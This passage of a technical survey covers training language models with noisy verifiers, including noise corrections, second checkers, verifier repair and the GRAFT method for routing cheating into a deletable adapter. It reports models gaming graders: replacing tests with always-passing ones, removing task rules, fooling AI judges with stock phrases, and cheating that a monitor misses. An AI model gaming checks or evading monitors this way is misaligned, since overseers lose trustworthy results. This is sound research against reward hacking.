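If a designer knows the error rates, training can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections from the assumption that errors are random. The *backward* correction replaces each verdict r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

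A correct answer passes with probability 1 − α, so its corrected reward averages (1 − α − β)/(1 − α − β) = 1. A wrong answer passes with probability β, so its corrected reward averages 0. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a pass counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14. If both error rates are 0.45, these rewards become 5.5 and −4.5, so a few mistaken verdicts can dominate an update.

The *forward* correction needs only α. It reweights the terms of the update so that their average direction matches the one correct verdicts would give. One weighting with this property is

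$$w = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the verifier accepts the answer} \\ -(1-\alpha) & \text{if it rejects the answer} \end{cases}$$

For a correct answer, the average weight is (1 − α)α − α(1 − α) = 0. For a wrong answer, it is βα − (1 − β)(1 − α) = −J. On average, training leaves correct answers alone and pushes the model away from wrong ones. β affects only the strength of the push, so the designer doesn't need to know it. The weights lie between −1 and 1, which avoids the extreme values of the backward correction. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

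When J is positive, random errors leave the average update pointing the right way even without these corrections. In an ordinary policy-gradient method, the backward correction multiplies the average update by 1/J, which should help most when training is short or when a KL penalty pulls against the rewards. The forward weights differ by 1, just as the original scores do, so they change how much the updates vary but not their average. GRPO's normalisation would cancel either change, so the corrections come after that step, as Gupta and Joshi note.

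Cai and colleagues estimate α during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, all correctly, and rejects 400. If the model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds that 10 were correct, the checker has probably rejected about 100 correct answers in total. That makes about 700 correct answers overall, so α is about 100/700 = 0.14.

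Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when wrongful rejections depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues gained only 1.2–2.8 points over rule-based rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates from labelled examples, applied a similar correction to reward models, and gained up to 6.7 points on maths.

Neither correction can compensate for a bad answer key. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on labels that repeated the model's own mistakes, and it failed even with the true error rates. If half the labels are wrong, the average α is about 0.5, but on any one problem the checker accepts either all the correct answers or none of them. The correction gives an accepted answer +0.5 and a rejected one −0.5, so it still rewards the mistake wherever the label is wrong. The correction also can't restore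 a correct behaviour that the model no longer produces, which takes exploration or replay.

Milder departures from random errors may matter less. In *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), noise correction reached 72.4% accuracy when the two error rates were equal and 71.3% when two verifiers made correlated errors. The competing method RC-VAPO did 1.6–2.0 points better under all five kinds of noise tested, with about half the coverage (0.37–0.42, against 0.80–0.87).

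### A second check for rejected answers

A designer can also try to reverse wrongful rejections instead of adjusting for them. TinyV, from Xu, Li and colleagues, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to review only the answers that the rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, this added 2.6–2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. A similar combination from Huang, Zeng and colleagues added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

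The second check can also accept wrong answers that the first had caught. If the first checker has error rates α₁ and β₁, the second has α₂ and β₂, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

$$\alpha = \alpha_1\alpha_2 \qquad \beta = \beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)\beta_2$$

On MATH-500, the rule-based checker had α₁ = 0.104 and β₁ = 0, and the language-model judge had α₂ = 0.162 and β₂ = 0.336. Using that judge as the second check would cut α to 0.017 but raise β to 0.336, so J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. The second check raises J only if α₁(1 − α₂) is greater than (1 − β₁)β₂, which here would require β₂ to be below 0.087.

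TinyV's β doesn't seem to have been published. Its gains suggest that β was low enough on those questions, where the first checker rejected at least 20% of correct answers and so left more of them to recover. The risk could grow during training if the model learns to write answers that fool the reviewer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols and stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average, and GPT-o1 to accept 6.0%. In another, simple patterns fooled verifiers that write out a judgement in up to 77.9% of cases, but verifiers that only output a score were robust to them, so score-only models may be safer reviewers.

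A more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily train a much better model. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the training reward instead raised the model's score by only 0.8 points.

When missed faults are the bigger problem, the designer can require two verifiers to agree before an answer passes. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar use this approach with a training method that gives extra weight to rare successes. If one of 16 answers passes, its weight is (16 − 1)/1 = 15, so a single missed fault can do a lot of harm. A second judge that misses a share q of faults cuts the error rate from p to about pq, provided that the judges err independently. Independence is a strong assumption, since nine frontier judges in one study provided only about two independent votes. Requiring agreement also adds wrongful rejections,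 and would raise α to 0.25 for the two MATH-500 verifiers.

### Fewer missed faults or a higher J?

Gupta and Joshi list two conflicting recommendations as an unresolved dispute. One is to prioritise precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which mostly means avoiding missed faults. The other, from Rad and colleagues, is to maximise J, although they add that among verifiers with the same J, those that miss many faults often do more damage.

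Gupta and Joshi attribute the first recommendation to Plesner and colleagues, who say in the current version of their paper that their data can't settle the matter. For each group of answers, Plesner and colleagues chose at random whether to apply each type of error to the whole group, independently of the other type. If both errors occur, every advantage changes sign. If only one occurs, all the answers get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the verdicts are intact in 47.5% of groups, reversed in 2.5% and useless in 50%, and swapping the two rates leaves these shares unchanged. The two settings scored 0.896 and 0.878 in single runs, but the difference doesn't show which type of error is worse.

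Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with two AI judges. The smaller judge accepted more than 90% of correct programs but had lower precision than the larger one. The model trained with the smaller judge peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the model trained with the larger judge. They ran each setup only once, and a judge's precision depends partly on how good the trained model is.

For random errors, Rad and colleagues' formula for the gap between the advantages of good and bad answers, J/σ, suggests when each recommendation holds. Compare a strict verifier (α = 0.40, β = 0.05, J = 0.55) with a lenient one (α = 0.10, β = 0.25, J = 0.65):

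| Model's accuracy | Precision, strict | Precision, lenient | J/σ, strict | J/σ, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The strict verifier always has the higher precision, but it gives the stronger signal only while the model is right less than about a third of the time. So avoiding missed faults makes sense for hard tasks and early training, and the designer could relax the verifier as the model improves. With a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO, the verifier with the higher J is better however accurate the model is.

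When a model can exploit the verifier's errors, the J measured before training doesn't last, so a designer should give priority to any missed fault the model could reproduce, even if that lowers J. But when the agent can abstain and wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, wrongful penalties deserve more weight because they can stop the agent from answering at all.

A verifier with low precision can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool with a precision of only 25–39%. Using it to reweight the model's own majority votes improved training, but discarding every answer it rejected made training worse.

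### Repairing the verifier

Removing an error at its source often takes less work than compensating for it. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys. Zhang predicted where leaky tests would reward wrong code by auditing 16 sample programs per task, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. In another study, securing the graders of tool-using agents cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

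AI judges are harder to repair because new weaknesses keep appearing. One team fine-tuned a judge on strings known to fool it. The average number of wrong answers it accepted per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75–31% of the time.

A designer with an exact but expensive verifier could use it for some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using it once every 10 steps meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the rewarded word.

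Wu and Tang instead identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it strongly. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's activations, and they tested it on one kind of exploit.

### Confining cheating to removable parameters

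Penalising flagged cheating can leave a model with the kinds of cheating that its monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the monitor without letting it affect the reward. The method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to a frozen model. The *retain* adapter is meant to learn the task, and the *forget* adapter is meant to learn to cheat.

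Both adapters are active while the model works on the task. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, that attempt updates both adapters. A flagged attempt keeps its full reward but updates only the forget adapter, at double strength so that the flag doesn't weaken the overall push towards the behaviour. In separate "anchor" steps, the developers also train the retain adapter alone, usually on a similar task where cheating is impossible. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

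In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returned both its solution and the program that tested it, so the model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor caught every case of the first trick and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen some examples of cheating, and it cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

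With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using the first trick and removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

With GRAFT, the complete model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating to 1.6% of attempts, and the remaining model solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model when cheating was impossible. When both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%, so most of the reduction came from separating the updates.

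One reason this works is that flagged cheating still earns reward, so a model that already gets the full reward with one trick has little to gain from discovering another. But in some of the team's smaller experiments, the model used undetected tricks throughout training, and the retain adapter still learned little from them. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations, though they have little evidence for either. The forget adapter may make all cheating likely enough that another example barely changes the retain adapter, or it may absorb most of what the model learns from such examples.

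They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, about half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. This suggests a weaker tendency to cheat, although ignoring a user's instruction isn't always desirable. Without the prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and the version without separate updates solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run.

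GRAFT can fail in several ways. If the complete model cheats on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. In one such test, a penalty taught the task slightly better than GRAFT did. Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills. The retain adapter may learn undetected cheating if it has little in common with the detected kind. In two of six small test environments, performance fell to almost zero without anchor steps.

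The tests also favoured the method in some respects. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and their reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors and models of at most 8 billion parameters. In a version of the number task where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, the simpler method of using a special prompt during training and removing it afterwards did equally well.

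The monitors in these experiments were designed to err towards missing cheating rather than flagging honest work. In principle, a wrongful flag should do less harm under GRAFT than under a penalty, because the model loses only what the forget adapter learned from that attempt. A developer with several monitors could use the most reliable ones for penalties and the others for GRAFT.

### Matching remedies to errors

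Gupta and Joshi found that most remedies had been tested on only one kind of error, and none had been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The table shows what each remedy was tested on.

| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold with a larger penalty | Random errors, by calculation only | Compliant agents lose less | Fails if the penalty is capped, and can burden risk-averse agents |
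| Correction using both error rates | Random errors and real reward models | Up to 6.7 points on maths | Unstable when J is small |
| Correction using only α | Random and format-dependent wrongful rejections | 31.2, against 20.4 without it | Fails on labels that repeat the model's mistakes |
| Second check of rejected answers | Wrongful rejections by rule-based checkers | 2.3–2.8 points | Can admit new missed faults |
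| Rechecking labels | Wrong answer keys | The only remedy that worked | Covers only what is audited |
| Repairing test suites | Missed faults in short programs | Removed about half of the problem | Needs work on each task |
| Securing graders | Exploits by tool-using agents | 6.5% of cases down to 0.8% | Little testing during training |
| Retraining the judge | Strings that fool the judge | Prevented all eight collapses | New strings still work |
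| Exact verifier on some steps | Exploitable errors in arithmetic | Plateaus became delays | Preventing collapse takes every second step |
| Reducing the advantage of suspected shortcuts | Overwriting the grader | 99.9% cheating down to 24.9% | Needs access to activations |
| GRAFT | Cheating that a monitor only partly detects | 1.6% cheating, against about 26% with a penalty | Can lose useful skills, and is untested with AI judges in reinforcement learning |
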